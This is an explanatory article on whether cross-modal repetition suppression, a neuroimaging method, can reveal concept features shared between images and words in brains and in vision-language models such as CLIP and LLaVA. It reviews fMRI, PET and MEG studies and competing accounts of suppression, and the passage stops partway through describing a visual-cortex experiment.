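# Cross-modal repetition suppression as a test for shared concept features in vision-language models

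## What are repetition suppression, concept features and vision-language models?

Repetition suppression is a weaker response to a stimulus that comes shortly after the same stimulus, or after one that shares a property with it. Physiologists first recorded it in single neurons of the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. *Repetition suppression* (Barron, Garvert and Behrens, 2016) describes one such neuron, which responded strongly to a flash of light, then less and less as the flash repeated every two seconds, and recovered fully after fifteen minutes without it. Neuroimaging researchers later used the effect to take measurements in the human brain, and called the method fMRI adaptation.

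Some researchers use repetition suppression to look for concepts in the brain. A person sees a picture of a dog and then reads the word "dog". If a brain region responds less to the word than it otherwise would, researchers usually conclude that the region represents dogs, and not merely pictures or strings of letters. Presenting the same concept first in one modality, such as pictures, and then in another, such as written words, is called cross-modal repetition. The same test can be applied to vision-language models, which are neural networks that take both images and text as input, because they too might contain something that represents a dog in either form. But researchers devised the test to get around a weakness of brain scanners.

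### Voxels and repetition

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking the change in blood oxygen that accompanies it. It gives one reading for each small block of tissue, or voxel. According to Barron and colleagues, a typical voxel holds more than 100,000 neurons, and the reading reflects their pooled activity. In *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis*, Sapountzis, Schluppeck and colleagues (2010) infer from this that researchers cannot directly establish what the neurons inside a voxel are selective for.

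Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 neurons. A picture of a dog makes 100 of them fire, and the word "dog" also makes 100 fire, all at the same rate. The voxel's average response is the same for the picture and the word, whether the two sets of 100 are identical or have no neurons in common. The average therefore cannot show whether the picture and the word activate the same neurons.

Repetition is meant to distinguish these cases by making the response to one stimulus depend on which neurons the previous stimulus engaged. Barron and colleagues explain the logic using three transitions between stimuli. Each transition ends with the same stimulus, X, and the researcher measures the response to X.

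- X after X: the second presentation engages the neurons that have just responded, so the signal drops.
- X after an unrelated Y: the two stimuli engage different neurons, so the response to X should be undiminished.
- X after a partly similar Z: only the neurons common to both have just responded, so the signal should drop by an amount that grows with the overlap.

In the toy voxel, let each neuron fire at 70% of its usual strength if it has just fired. A word that engages the same 100 neurons as the picture then produces 70 units of activity where it would have produced 100. With no overlap it still produces 100, and with half the neurons in common it produces 85. The scanner still reports a single number per voxel, but the number now varies with the overlap. (The arithmetic assumes that every neuron weakens by the same fraction whatever made it fire before, which recordings from single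 neurons put in doubt.)

### The suppression index

Researchers need a way to compare drops between places that respond strongly and places that respond weakly. The suppression index, SI, expresses the drop as a fraction of the response after an unrelated item:

SI = (R_unrelated − R_repeat) / R_unrelated

If a region's response is 10 after an unrelated item and 7 after a repeat, then SI = (10 − 7) / 10 = 0.3, a reduction of 30%. An SI of 0 means no suppression, 1 means that the response has vanished, and a negative value means that repetition increased the response. The formula assumes that R_unrelated is positive. Papers differ in what they subtract and divide by, so published values are comparable only where the formulas match. *Visual Threat Location Impacts Brain‐Wide Visual Adaptation Networks*, a study of zebrafish, uses an index of the same form, but its baseline is the first presentation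 of the stimulus. An index that divided by the sum of the two responses would give 3/17, or about 0.18, for the responses of 10 and 7.

When a picture is followed by a word, both terms of the index are responses to the word, not the picture. R_repeat is the response to "dog" after a picture of a dog, and R_unrelated is the response to "dog" after an unrelated picture, such as one of a teapot.

The response times in *Functional Imaging of Conceptual Representations* (2012), a thesis project at New York University, show the reason. Participants judged whether items were natural or manmade. Each item appeared as a photograph, a written word or a spoken word, then reappeared one to four trials later in the same form or a different one. On first presentation, participants took an average of 1,244 milliseconds to respond to a spoken word and 778 milliseconds to respond to a picture. When a spoken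 word followed a picture of the same item, they took 1,192 milliseconds. That is 53% slower than the response to a picture, because speech takes time to hear, but the effect of repetition is the roughly 4% gain in speed over the first presentation of a spoken word. The study also compared brain responses to words with those to other words, and pictures with other pictures, although the baseline was again a first presentation rather than one that followed a chosen unrelated item.

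Because a picture and a spoken word have almost nothing perceptual in common, researchers infer that a region showing suppression from one to the other must process something beyond the current percept. Two other effects could also explain the reduced response. Inherited suppression is a reduced response in one stage caused by weaker or altered input from an earlier stage, so the drop may not have begun in the region where it appears. Expectation suppression is a reduced response to a stimulus because the person predicted it, whether or not it was a repeat.

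### Units, directions and transformers

The nearest thing to a neuron in an artificial network is a unit, a single element whose activation is one number. A layer's activations for a given input form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A researcher with access to the model can give it a picture of a dog and read every activation, or carry out an intervention, which means changing an activation or a connection inside the model to see the effect. Nothing in the model corresponds to a voxel, so the pooling problem that made repetition valuable in neuroimaging is absent, and a suppression test on a model would need some other justification.

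Concepts are not easy to find even with direct access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes many units as polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. A common explanation is that networks encode more concepts than they have units, so they spread each concept over many units. This is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic units can arise in other ways.

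If concepts are spread out like this, we should look for directions, which are weighted combinations of units. For example, if a layer of three units has activations (2, 1, 0) and a direction has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0. This number is the projection of the activation vector onto the direction, and it measures how strongly the direction's feature is present. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions work well for many concepts, but the survey also lists representations that no single direction captures.

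A concept feature is a unit or direction that represents a concept regardless of which modality conveys it. Units are part of the architecture, but researchers propose features, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as "hypotheses about variables used by the model". A suppression experiment would be one way to test such a hypothesis.

Most of the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes updates from these vectors and adds them back, using two kinds of component. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The current position produces a query, each position it can draw on produces a key, and attention adds more content from positions whose keys better match the query. The second,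 a small network called a multilayer perceptron, transforms each position's vector separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which attention brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the vector at one position, and the multilayer perceptron there combines them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. This second, smaller network learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which commonly has several times more features than the layer has units. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and feature activity, so that only a handful of features are active for any one token. A researcher then labels a feature by inspecting the inputs that activate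 it most. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained such a dictionary on 1.5 billion tokens from captioned images, with image and text tokens shuffled together, so a single feature could in principle respond to both, though it need not. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) formally models each concept as having one direction for images and another for text, and the two may differ.

### A dog in two kinds of model

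In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) defines a vision-language model as a function from visual and textual inputs to some output, such as a sentence or a matching score. A common way to feed a photograph to a transformer is to cut it into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each square into a vector. The squares then serve as units of input, as words do in a text.

A two-encoder model processes images and text separately and compares the results. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. The image encoder turns the photograph of the dog into one vector, and the text encoder turns the word "dog", alone or in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", into another. A linear map carries each vector into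 a common space, where CLIP scales both to length 1 and measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each training batch of N pairs gives N correct matches and N² − N incorrect ones, and training adjusts the encoders to raise the cosines of the correct matches and lower the others. Dog photographs and the word "dog" end up close together in the common space, but neither encoder ever receives the other's input, so the picture cannot alter the vector for the word.

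A decoder model places image tokens and text tokens in one sequence, where later tokens can draw on earlier ones. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and much-studied example. LLaVA passes the photograph through CLIP's image encoder, and a learned matrix converts the resulting vectors into tokens the same size as the language model's word tokens. Most current large vision-language models have the same three parts, an image encoder, a connecting layer and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026). If the word "dog" comes after the photograph, attention can carry information from the image tokens into the residual stream at the position of "dog" over successive layers, so the vector there may reflect the picture as well as the word.

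A decoder model also predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every possible one. The surprisal of the token that follows is the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 after a picture of a teapot and the words "a photo of a", and 0.5 after a picture of a dog and the same words. The surprisal of "dog" then falls from about 6.6 bits to 1 bit. A cross-modal repeat is thus usually also a more predictable word, and expectation suppression in the brain likewise concerns predictable stimuli.

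### Three claims about a concept feature

"The model has a dog feature" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the same unit or direction responds to both modalities, so that photographs of dogs and the word "dog" both raise its activation. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports preliminary evidence of this in LLaVA. For each object class tested, the study compared the 1% of dictionary features most active for images with the 1% most active for text, and found that the two groups overlapped for most classes. In a two-encoder model, the image encoder and the text encoder have no units in common, so a unit or direction can respond to both modalities only in the common space at the end. Printed words are an exception, because a photograph of a word goes through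 the image encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues tested units in CLIP with dictionary words rendered as images. They also found a "Spider-Man" unit, among others, and drew an explicit parallel with multimodal neurons in the human brain.

A unit that responds to dogs in both modalities may respond equally to cats, to anything with fur, or to every photograph and every noun, so the claim that it is specific to dogs needs separate evidence. Features that are always active would produce an overlap between images and text for any class. Testing specificity means presenting other concepts in both modalities, some close to dogs, like wolves, and some remote, like teapots, and checking that the unit responds more strongly to dogs in each modality.

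The strongest claim is that the model uses the unit as that concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes this in its definition of a feature, whose activation must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept. A unit could respond only to dogs and still have no effect on later layers. Only an intervention can rule this out. Lowering the activation should impair the model's handling of dogs, in both pictures and words, without affecting its handling of teapots, and raising it should push the output towards dogs. Even a successful intervention doesn't show how much of the concept the feature accounts for. In the survey's example, researchers found a direction in the residual stream that steers a chatbot towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the same model may also represent refusal.

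## How did cross-modal suppression come to count as evidence for concepts in the brain?

A weaker response to "dog" after a picture of a dog is only a measurement. Getting from there to a concept takes several assumptions, which are easier to examine as numbered premises:

1. The picture and the word share no perceptual features.
2. Repetition suppression between two stimuli requires neurons that respond to both.
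3. Nothing else about the trial, such as attention, expectation or weaker input from another region, reduces the response.
4. So the region contains neurons that respond to both the picture and the word, and those neurons represent the concept.

Recordings from single neurons in macaques count against premise 2. The use of suppression to look for mirror neurons (cells that respond both to performing an action and to seeing it) also depends on this premise. Premise 3 is hard for any experiment to satisfy. For example, Amado, Kovács and colleagues (2018) raise the possibility in *Neuroimaging results suggest the role of prediction in cross-domain priming* that when a person's name precedes their face, the name lets the viewer predict the face.

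Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the picture and the word share nothing except the concept. But a picture of a dog and the word "dog" also share a name, if the viewer silently names the picture. They belong to the same category too, so they call for the same answer if the task is to sort animals from objects.

Premise 1 also describes the stimuli rather than the activity they evoke, which is what matters. Reading "dog" may bring a dog's appearance to mind. In *Cross-modal representation of spoken and written word meaning in left pars triangularis*, Liuzzi and colleagues (2017) give a related reason why some researchers avoid pictures. A picture's appearance varies with its meaning, whereas a word's form is far more arbitrary. Dogs and wolves look alike in photographs, for example, though their written names are quite different. Comparing written with spoken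 words avoids that problem but introduces another, because both are the same word, with the same pronunciation. Most of the evidence below has one of these two problems.

### From priming to suppression

The inference grew out of research on priming, a change in how readily someone identifies or produces an item after encountering it before. Behavioural experiments had found that priming often shrinks when the item changes modality between encounters, for example from print to speech, but usually doesn't disappear. Buckner, Koutstaal and colleagues (2000), in *Functional MRI evidence for a role of frontal and inferior temporal cortex*, took this to suggest that priming has one component tied to perceptual form and another that is amodal, or independent of modality. Brain scans offered a way to find the amodal component, since researchers already knew that primed items produce less activity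 than new ones in many regions.

Some of the early evidence came from repeating items *within* a modality and checking whether the same region responded less in each modality. In *Semantic Repetition Priming for Verbal and Pictorial Knowledge* (1997), Wagner, Desmond and colleagues found that activity in the left inferior prefrontal cortex fell when people processed the meaning of the same word or the same picture a second time. They concluded that the region helps process meaning regardless of perceptual form.

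Buckner and colleagues did a similar experiment with print and speech. Their participants saw or heard the beginning of a word, such as "pur", and silently completed it. When the same beginnings were repeated, activity fell in the left frontal cortex and part of the left inferior temporal cortex, whether the cue was visual or auditory. Activity recovered when new beginnings appeared. The auditory cortex responded strongly to the spoken cues but barely changed with repetition. The temporal result was surprising because that region adjoins the visual areas, and the researchers suggested that frontal cortex was partly driving the effect there.

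Neither experiment repeated an item across modalities, so their results don't show that the same neurons respond to both pictures and words. Suppose 100 of the toy voxel's neurons respond to pictures and a different 100 respond to words. Repeating a picture weakens the picture neurons' response, and repeating a word weakens the word neurons' response, so the voxel's response drops both times even though no neuron responds to both. *Task specific Repetition Priming in Left Inferior Prefrontal Cortex* points out that a drop after exact repetition can't be attributed to conceptual processing alone, because perceptual processing is repeated too.

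The location of the drop in activity also doesn't show whether it reflects perceptual or conceptual processing. *Neural Correlates of Repetition Priming*, a meta-analysis of 65 fMRI studies, found suppression in the left inferior frontal gyrus and left fusiform gyrus in both perceptual and conceptual priming tasks. It found no region involved in only one kind of task.

### Early experiments that crossed modalities

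An early peer-reviewed experiment across modalities used positron emission tomography (PET), which measures regional blood flow. In *Auditory Priming within and across Modalities*, Badgaiyan, Schacter and Alpert (1999) had eight people study some words in print and others in speech. The participants then heard the first syllable of a word and answered with the first word that came to mind. After studying words in print, they completed 48.1% of the syllables with a studied word, against a baseline of 19.1%. This priming was substantial, but the brain data were much weaker. No region passed the threshold for unpredicted differences. Blood flow tended to fall in the left angular gyrus, which earlier work had linked to the sounds of words, and to rise in prefrontal areas linked to deliberate recall. The researchers called both results suggestive trends, and neither suggests a concept.

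The same experiment also gave a reason for caution about inferring a region's function from suppression. When people heard words at study and then heard syllables at test, blood flow fell in the extrastriate cortex, a visual area, although nothing visual had been repeated. It didn't fall there when they had studied the words in print. Badgaiyan and colleagues considered three possible explanations, which were visual imagery, a general damping of visual areas during listening, and a non-visual role for part of the region. They thought the first two unlikely.

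Other PET studies differed even on the direction of the cross-modal effect. In *Visual word stem completion priming within and across modalities*, Schacter, Badgaiyan and Alpert reversed the order, presenting spoken words before written ones, and again found increased prefrontal blood flow. But *Brain activity during intra- and cross-modal priming*, which also went from speech to print, reported a decrease at the border of the left inferior temporal and fusiform gyri, larger than the decrease for speech followed by speech. That area had earlier been associated with reading and with retrieving words in any modality, so the result fits a shared word at least as well as a shared concept.

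All of these experiments used words. Evidence on words and pictures was scarce, at least for tasks that required understanding a picture rather than naming it. *A Large N400 but No BOLD Effect*, which recorded EEG and fMRI at the same time, could cite only one fMRI experiment with word primes and picture targets, and that experiment showed the word and the picture together.

### The nine-condition study

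*Functional Imaging of Conceptual Representations*, the thesis project whose response times illustrated the suppression index, presented each object twice, each time as a picture, a written word or a spoken word. This gave nine conditions, each with 26 objects per person, and the researchers rotated the sets of objects between conditions from one participant to the next. They scanned 20 people and analysed 16, excluding three for technical faults and one for poor performance. Participants made the natural-or-manmade judgment described earlier, with one to four trials between an item's two presentations.

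Priming appeared in all nine conditions, with a gain of 52 milliseconds for spoken words that followed pictures. Same-form repeats produced more priming than cross-modal ones, and the cross-modal conditions involving pictures produced the least.

The researchers selected brain regions where the response dropped in all four of these conditions: spoken to spoken, written to written, spoken to written, and written to spoken. They left out the cross-modal picture conditions because priming was weaker there, so they expected weaker suppression. They then measured the response in each region across all nine conditions.

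- The inferior frontal gyrus showed significant suppression in all nine.
- Perirhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, showed it in eight. The exception was a spoken word followed by a picture (p = .07).
- The fusiform gyrus showed it in five.
- The superior temporal sulcus showed it in three.

The inferior frontal gyrus is the best candidate for representing concepts based on the four-step inference alone. But the project also required suppression to be larger in the conditions where priming is larger, and so settled on perirhinal cortex. Perirhinal cortex and the fusiform gyrus met this requirement, with a reported correlation of .83, while the inferior frontal gyrus and superior temporal sulcus did not.

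The .83 is a Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. Nine conditions form 36 pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that have the same order on both measures minus the number that have opposite orders, divided by 36. Without ties, .83 means 33 pairs have the same order and 3 have opposite orders, since (33 − 3)/36 ≈ .83. Each data point is a condition averaged over people, so the correlation doesn't show that people with more suppression also had more priming.

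#### Selecting regions with words

Choosing regions by their response to words creates two problems. First, four of the eight significant results in perirhinal cortex were expected, because the region was selected for showing suppression in those four conditions. The other five conditions included pictures, and suppression was significant in four of them, which is evidence that the effect extends beyond print and speech. Second, a region that represents the names of things could show the same pattern. The researchers kept only photographs that at least 80% of a separate group labelled with the same word, and they used those labels as the word stimuli. A participant who silently named a photograph would therefore usually have produced the same word that appeared in the other conditions.

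The way regions were selected may also have inflated the correlation. The five conditions with the most robust priming were the four used to select regions, plus picture to picture. Selecting regions for a large drop in certain conditions tends to exaggerate the drop there, because a region is more likely to qualify when chance fluctuations enlarge its drop. Suppose these five conditions rank above the other four on both measures, and the order inside each group is random. The 5 × 4 = 20 pairs that span the groups then have the same order on both measures, the other 16 cancel out on average, and tau averages 20/36, or about .56. The observed .83 is higher than that, and two other regions selected in the same way showed no significant correlation, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. But it makes .83 an unreliable measure of how closely perirhinal suppression follows behaviour.

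#### Comparing second presentations with first ones

The project compared second presentations with first presentations, and second presentations always come later, so repetition is confounded with time. Slow changes, such as scanner drift or fatigue, should matter little when only a few trials separate the pair. The larger difficulty is that a second presentation does more than repeat the concept. The participant may recognise the item and pay it less attention, and the correct button is the same as before. A faster decision may also lower the fMRI signal simply because the brain spends less time on the task. Suppression could therefore correlate with priming in any region that stays active until the decision.

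In experiments within a single modality, changing the task eliminated suppression in perirhinal cortex and the fusiform gyrus. The manuscript cites these experiments as evidence that the two regions represent more than the stimulus, but the results could equally mean that the suppression depended on repeating a decision.

Other studies give mixed support to the idea that perirhinal cortex combines information across modalities. *Binding crossmodal object features in perirhinal cortex* (Taylor, Moss and colleagues, 2006) found that activity there varied with meaning, for example with whether the features presented in two modalities belonged together. *Left perirhinal cortex codes for similarity in meaning between written words* (Liuzzi, Bruffaerts and colleagues, 2015) found that written words with similar meanings evoked similar patterns of activity in the region, but found no such effect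 for spoken words or between written and spoken words. *Experience transforms crossmodal object representations in the anterior temporal lobes* (Li, Ladyka-Wojcik and colleagues, 2024) taught people to associate new shapes with new sounds, and found that perirhinal cortex was initially biased towards the shapes but became less so with learning. Experience may make the region less visual without making it fully independent of modality.

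### Written and spoken words in one region

The more recent *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations* (Wang, Dubarry and colleagues, 2025) controlled for time and used cross-modal suppression to decide between three hypotheses about the visual word form area. This patch on the underside of the left hemisphere is important for reading but also responds to speech. It might contain only neurons for written words, which speech reaches after conversion into spelling. It might contain multimodal neurons that respond to a word in either form. Or it might contain separate but intermixed neurons for written and spoken words.

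They scanned 22 native French speakers. Each trial presented two words, either the same word twice or two different words, in one of four orders: written–written, spoken–spoken, written–spoken or spoken–written. This gave eight conditions of 12 trials each. Each word lasted 820 milliseconds, with a gap of 246 milliseconds between them. Participants pressed a button only when they detected a made-up word, and nobody told them that the words came in pairs. Suppression was the response to a different-word pair minus the response to a same-word pair in the same order, so the timing matched.

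| | Written → written | Spoken → spoken | Written → spoken | Spoken → written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by written-word neurons only | Suppression | None | None | None |
| Predicted by multimodal neurons | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression |
| Predicted by separate populations | Suppression | Suppression | None | None |
| Found in the visual word form area | Significant (d = 0.85) | Significant (d = 0.33) | Not significant | Not significant |
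| Found in the left posterior superior temporal sulcus | Significant | Significant | Significant | Significant |

(Cohen's d expresses an effect in units of its standard deviation.)

Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern in the visual word form area as consistent with separate populations of neurons. The toy voxel produces the same pattern when its two populations share no neurons. If Wang and colleagues had tested only within-modality repeats, as Wagner and colleagues and Buckner and colleagues did, the area would have looked amodal.

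The result depends on a null finding, though, and the cross-modal effects only narrowly missed significance, with p values above .065. Spoken–spoken suppression was significant at p < .042 in a one-tailed test, but the 95% confidence interval for its effect size ran from −0.28 to 0.94. One result on each side of .05 is weak evidence that the two effects differ. The comparison also favoured same-form repeats, which were physically identical. The researchers say that a new font or speaker for the second word would make the comparison fairer. They also warn that a larger sample might reveal cross-modal suppression, and they cite a brain-stimulation study that found some multimodal sites in the region.

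Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort patterns of brain activity, to distinguish real words from made-up ones. In the visual word form area, classifiers succeeded with written words, and a more flexible kind succeeded with spoken words too, but none trained on one modality worked on the other. This agrees with the suppression data, although distinguishing words from non-words falls far short of identifying a concept. The researchers also recorded from 11 electrode contacts in the same area in four patients with epilepsy. They found suppression within each modality, but the contacts responded so much more strongly to written words than to spoken ones that the difference would have masked any cross-modal effect.

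The suppression in the left posterior superior temporal sulcus shows that the method could detect a cross-modal effect where researchers expected one, but it is not yet evidence of a concept there. Taylor and colleagues found that this region, unlike perirhinal cortex, did not respond to differences in meaning, and they described it as combining perceptual features before meaning is processed. A spoken word and its written form could share a link between sounds and letters in that region, rather than a concept.

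### Decoding across pictures and words

Researchers can use decoding to look for shared representations without relying on premise 2, because decoding doesn't require one stimulus to weaken the response to another. They train a classifier to identify concepts from the brain activity that words evoke, then test it on the activity that pictures evoke. If it still identifies the concepts, the two kinds of activity must have something in common.

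Dirani and Pylkkänen (2023), in *MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Encode Visual but Not Lexical Representations*, did this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses sensors around the head to record the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Twenty-five people judged whether each of 16 things was animate, seeing each one 40 times as a picture and 40 times as a written word. Classifiers trained on responses to words identified pictures at above the chance rate of 1 in 16, using activity from about 250 to 600 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. Classifiers trained on responses to pictures failed on words. The researchers suggest that the picture-trained classifiers relied on low-level visual detail, which is plentiful in the response to a picture and absent from the response to a word.

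They then examined what the successful classifiers had learned by checking which concepts they treated as similar. These similarities matched lists of the concepts' features, such as "has a tail", and ratings of how the concepts look. They did not match ratings of how the concepts sound, or how common their names are. The overlap between the word and the picture was therefore partly visual. This casts some doubt on premise 1, because the word "cat" has none of the perceptual features of a cat, but reading it appears to evoke some. The overlap was probably not a memory of the particular photograph, because the similarities didn't match those that an image-recognition network computed from the photographs.

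The evidence against shared names is weaker, because word frequency is a single number per word, and a brain that silently named every picture would not necessarily arrange those names by frequency.

Above-chance accuracy also doesn't show how specific the shared information is. Participants pressed one button for animate things and another for inanimate things, whether they saw a word or a picture. If half of the 16 concepts were animate, a classifier that could detect only animacy, or only preparation to press a particular button, would be right 1 time in 8 (12.5%), twice the chance rate. The natural-or-manmade judgment in the nine-condition study has the same drawback, because each item again required the same answer whatever its form.

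Dirani and Pylkkänen acknowledge that a classifier could find activity common to words and pictures even if the brain had no representation shared by both. Reading "cat" might activate a representation specific to words, which in turn activates a separate one specific to pictures. The same process could explain suppression. If the word neurons for "cat" activate the picture neurons for "cat", and an earlier picture has already fatigued the picture neurons, the picture neurons will respond less when the word appears.

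## What weakens the inference in the brain itself?

Fatigue, in which neurons that have recently fired respond less strongly, is only one explanation for why repetition lowers a response. Under some of the others, a picture of a dog could weaken the response to the word "dog" even if no neuron responded to both.

### Four accounts of the same drop

Suppose 100 neurons in the toy voxel respond to the word "dog", and repetition cuts the voxel's response from 100 to 70. At least four things could explain the drop.

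- Under fatigue, each of the 100 neurons fires at 70% of its usual strength, because the neuron, or the synapses that feed it, has not recovered.
- Under sharpening, 70 neurons tuned closely to dogs fire as before, and 30 loosely tuned ones drop out.
- Under facilitation, all 100 neurons fire at full strength but finish sooner, and the scanner, which adds up activity over seconds, registers less of it.
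- Under prediction, other areas send the voxel a forecast of the coming stimulus, and its neurons signal only the mismatch between forecast and input. Repeats are easy to forecast, so the mismatch is small.

The prediction account poses the most difficulty for using repetition suppression to find concepts. Auksztulewicz and Friston (2016), in *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding*, develop it as part of a general theory in which the brain perceives by reducing mismatches between its predictions and its sensory input. If they are right, anything that makes "dog" likely should weaken the response to it, including the words "beware of the". Premise 2, that suppression between two stimuli requires neurons that respond to both, would then be false.

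Recordings from single neurons count against sharpening and facilitation as general explanations. In the studies that Barron and colleagues review, the responses of the most selective neurons usually weaken the most, which is the opposite of what sharpening predicts, although sharpening does appear once new stimuli have become highly familiar. Neurons also don't respond faster to repeats, which facilitation requires. Facilitation was attractive partly because it would also explain priming, but in monkeys the amount of suppression does not correlate with the amount of priming. Results in humans conflict. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation of the left frontal cortex disrupted both suppression and priming, but other experiments found no positive relationship between the two. It is therefore risky to require that suppression correlate with priming, as the nine-condition study did to identify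 perirhinal cortex.

The fatigue explanation has problems too, at least in its simplest form. If firing tires a neuron, a longer first stimulus should tire it more. Kuravi and Vogels, in *Effect of adapter duration on repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex* (2017), showed macaques a first stimulus for 300 to 3,000 milliseconds, and on average the duration did not affect the suppression that followed. Kar and Krekelberg, in *Testing the assumptions underlying fMRI adaptation using intracortical recordings in area MT* (2016), also concluded that fatigue did not explain the reduction they measured in a motion-sensitive area of the macaque brain.

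Repetition suppression might also arise because inhibition from neighbouring neurons builds up with repetition. But in *GABAergic and cholinergic modulation of repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex*, Kuravi and Vogels (2018) injected a drug that blocks one of the main receptors for inhibition, and repetition suppression increased. They describe the mechanisms in this area as still poorly understood.

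### Working back from voxels to neurons

Most human studies measure only voxels, not individual neurons. In *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural scaling*, Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018) therefore simulated voxels containing many neurons with tuning curves, to find which changes in the neurons would reproduce the changes seen in fMRI. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a grating, and peaks at the neuron's preferred value.

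Repetition could lower the curves (scaling), narrow them (sharpening), move their peaks away from the repeated stimulus (repulsion) or move their peaks towards it (attraction). Each change could affect all neurons equally (global), mostly those that prefer something close to the repeated stimulus (local), or mostly those that prefer something far from it (remote). Combining the four changes with these three options gave 12 models.

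The researchers compared the models with two existing sets of fMRI data. In one, people saw faces and scrambled faces, and the measurements came from a face-responsive region. In the other, people saw gratings at two angles, and the measurements came from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Six features of the data had to come out right:

- the change in the average response
- the change in how similar the voxel patterns were for two stimuli of the same class
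- the change in how similar they were for stimuli of different classes
- the change in the gap between those two similarities, which measures how easily a classifier could tell the classes apart
- whether the drop depended on how selective a voxel was
- whether the drop depended on how strongly a voxel responded overall

Repetition made the two classes easier to tell apart for gratings and harder for faces. No single feature was enough to identify one model. When the parameters could take different values for each feature, six models could fit the face data and three could fit the grating data. When one set of values had to fit all six features of an experiment, only local scaling fit, and it did so in both experiments. Local scaling resembles fatigue because it most weakens the neurons that respond most strongly to the repeated stimulus.

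Ramírez and Merriam (2020), in *Forward models of repetition suppression depend critically on assumptions of noise and granularity*, reported an error in the original paper's code. The paper described noise drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the code drew it uniformly from 0 to 0.1, which gives a twelfth of the variance. With the noise corrected, the winning model missed three of the six features for gratings, and none of the 648 versions of local scaling they tested matched all six. At lower noise levels, local sharpening also matched all six. Doubling the granularity, which is the number of differently tuned clusters of neurons in each simulated voxel, reversed the model's prediction about whether repetition helps a classifier.

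In *Reply to 'Forward models of repetition suppression depend critically on assumptions'* (2020), Alink and colleagues accepted that they should have explored more noise levels, and they repeated their search, varying noise and granularity together. Local scaling and local sharpening could both fit the grating data, but sharpening could do so only at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 89, compared with about 32 for scaling. Only local scaling could fit the face data, at a ratio of about 5.

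Alink and colleagues' case for local scaling now rests mostly on their face experiment. Ramírez and Merriam estimated that the real data were much noisier than any simulation that reproduced all six features of the data. Alink and colleagues reply that nobody has a straightforward way to measure the signal-to-noise ratio of single-trial patterns. Local scaling remains the best-supported of the 12 models tested, but facilitation was not among them, and a tuning curve could shrink because of either synaptic fatigue or successful prediction. Both experiments also repeated pictures after pictures, so they did not test suppression across modalities.

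### Neurons that respond equally to two images

Even if neurons' responses do scale down, the toy voxel calculation assumes that they weaken by the same fraction whatever made the neurons fire before. Sawamura, Orban and Vogels (2006), in *Selectivity of Neuronal Adaptation Does Not Match Response Selectivity*, tested this in macaque inferotemporal cortex. They found neurons that responded about equally to two different images, A and B, and compared the response to A after A with the response to A after B. The response weakened in both cases, but less after B. An image that did not make a neuron fire had no effect on its response to the next image.

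Suppose a picture and a word drive the same 100 neurons, but the picture reduces each neuron's response to the word by 15%, whereas repeating the word would reduce it by 30%. The voxel's response is then 85. By the earlier arithmetic, 85 means that half the neurons are shared, when all of them are.

Barron and colleagues take the result to mean that suppression lies at least partly in a neuron's inputs. If firing alone caused it, showing B first would reduce the neuron's response to A as much as showing A first did, since the neuron fired equally to both. But A and B reach the neuron through partly different synapses, so only their shared synapses are fatigued when A follows B. Suppression between two stimuli therefore reflects shared inputs as well as shared neurons.

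They reply that this may matter less for a whole voxel than for a single cell. Most of a cortical neuron's inputs come from neighbours within a millimetre or two, so much of the fatigue occurs within the same voxel. Total suppression could then still be a fair guide to the population's selectivity. They acknowledge that nobody has checked whether average suppression matches average selectivity across an unbiased sample of neurons.

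The reply is weakest for pictures and words. Two photographs of dogs share much of their route through the visual system, but a photograph and a printed word probably share much less. Even if the same neurons represent dogs in both forms, their inputs from pictures and words may overlap very little, and the suppression between the two could be too small to detect. A null result, such as the one Wang and colleagues reported in the visual word form area, is therefore hard to interpret.

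### Suppression passed on from earlier areas

Inherited suppression is a more serious threat, because it can make a region appear to represent something it does not. Larsson and Harrison (2015), in *Spatial specificity and inheritance of adaptation in human visual cortex*, worked out how to trace suppression to its source. Neurons in V1 respond to smaller patches of the visual field than neurons in later areas do. Suppression that starts in a later area should therefore persist when the second stimulus appears slightly to one side of the first, while suppression inherited from V1 should fade over the same short distance as it does in V1.

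Participants saw patches of moving dots or gratings for four seconds, followed half a second later by a one-second probe. The probe patches moved in either the same direction or the opposite one, and appeared in the same places or up to 0.825 of a patch width away. Participants counted letters at the centre of the screen throughout, to keep their attention constant. The analysis covered nine people.

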